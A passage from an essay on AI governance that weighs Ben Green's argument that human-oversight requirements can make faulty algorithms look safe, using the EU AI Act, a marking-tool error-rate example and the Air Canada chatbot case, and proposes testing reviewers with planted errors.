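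Neither law sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch for their involvement to count as meaningful. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of meaningful involvement than the approval rate or a written procedure.

These laws will rarely help someone in Moffatt's position, because a chatbot that misstates a refund rule probably hasn't made the kind of decision about a customer that the laws cover. University admission and a bank's refusal of credit are much clearer examples of such decisions.

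### Whether oversight rules make things worse

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. In his view, the requirement then makes faulty systems look safe without correcting them. Agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the agencies and their suppliers can blame the person assigned to oversee them.

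Human review can leave students worse off if it leads schools to accept a less accurate marking tool. Suppose a school system would refuse a tool with an error rate above 3% if no teacher reviewed its marks, but accepts one with a 6% error rate because teachers do. If the teachers catch 40% of the errors, 3.6% of marks are still wrong, compared with at most 3% if the school system had kept to its stricter limit and used no reviewers. Teachers would have to catch at least half of the errors for students to be no worse off.

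The first part of Green's argument is well supported. Tutors agreed with two thirds of an AI's wrong labels, and teachers corrected only part of a wrong mark even when they could see which answers were right. The second part depends on what organisations would have done without the reviewers, which is much harder to observe. Some reports treat weak signs of oversight as proof of safety. For example, Stanford SCALE's notes cited tutors' approval rate as evidence that an AI tutor could work alone, but this doesn't show that anyone bought a worse system as a result.

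One reply is that poor oversight should be improved. Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest what to change, such as a reviewer's workload or the penalty for overriding the system. Green's own proposal leaves room for this, since it would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm. The disagreement is therefore partly about who must justify the algorithm and its oversight, and when.

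Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several other roles, including justifying decisions and treating the people affected with dignity. The Air Canada employee who admitted the chatbot's mistake was too late to prevent it, but did give Moffatt an honest answer. A company might keep people for such reasons even if they caught few errors, provided it didn't rely on them to prevent errors.

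Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is meant in particular for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", and the Act has separate rules on matters such as risk management and accuracy. If those rules keep bad systems off the market, reviewers only have to deal with the remaining risks. But having reviewers can still lead a regulator or a school to accept a higher error rate than it otherwise would, so Green's objection is much weaker only if the accuracy requirement is set as though nobody were checking.

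The first half of Green's proposal would suit a company or a school well, though public approval would be excessive for a shop's refund chatbot. Before launch, either could plant errors in a few hundred drafts and have its own reviewers check them at their normal pace. If a company's reviewers caught only 40%, it would know that most of the system's errors would reach customers, and could fix the system or give the reviewers more time before anyone relied on it.
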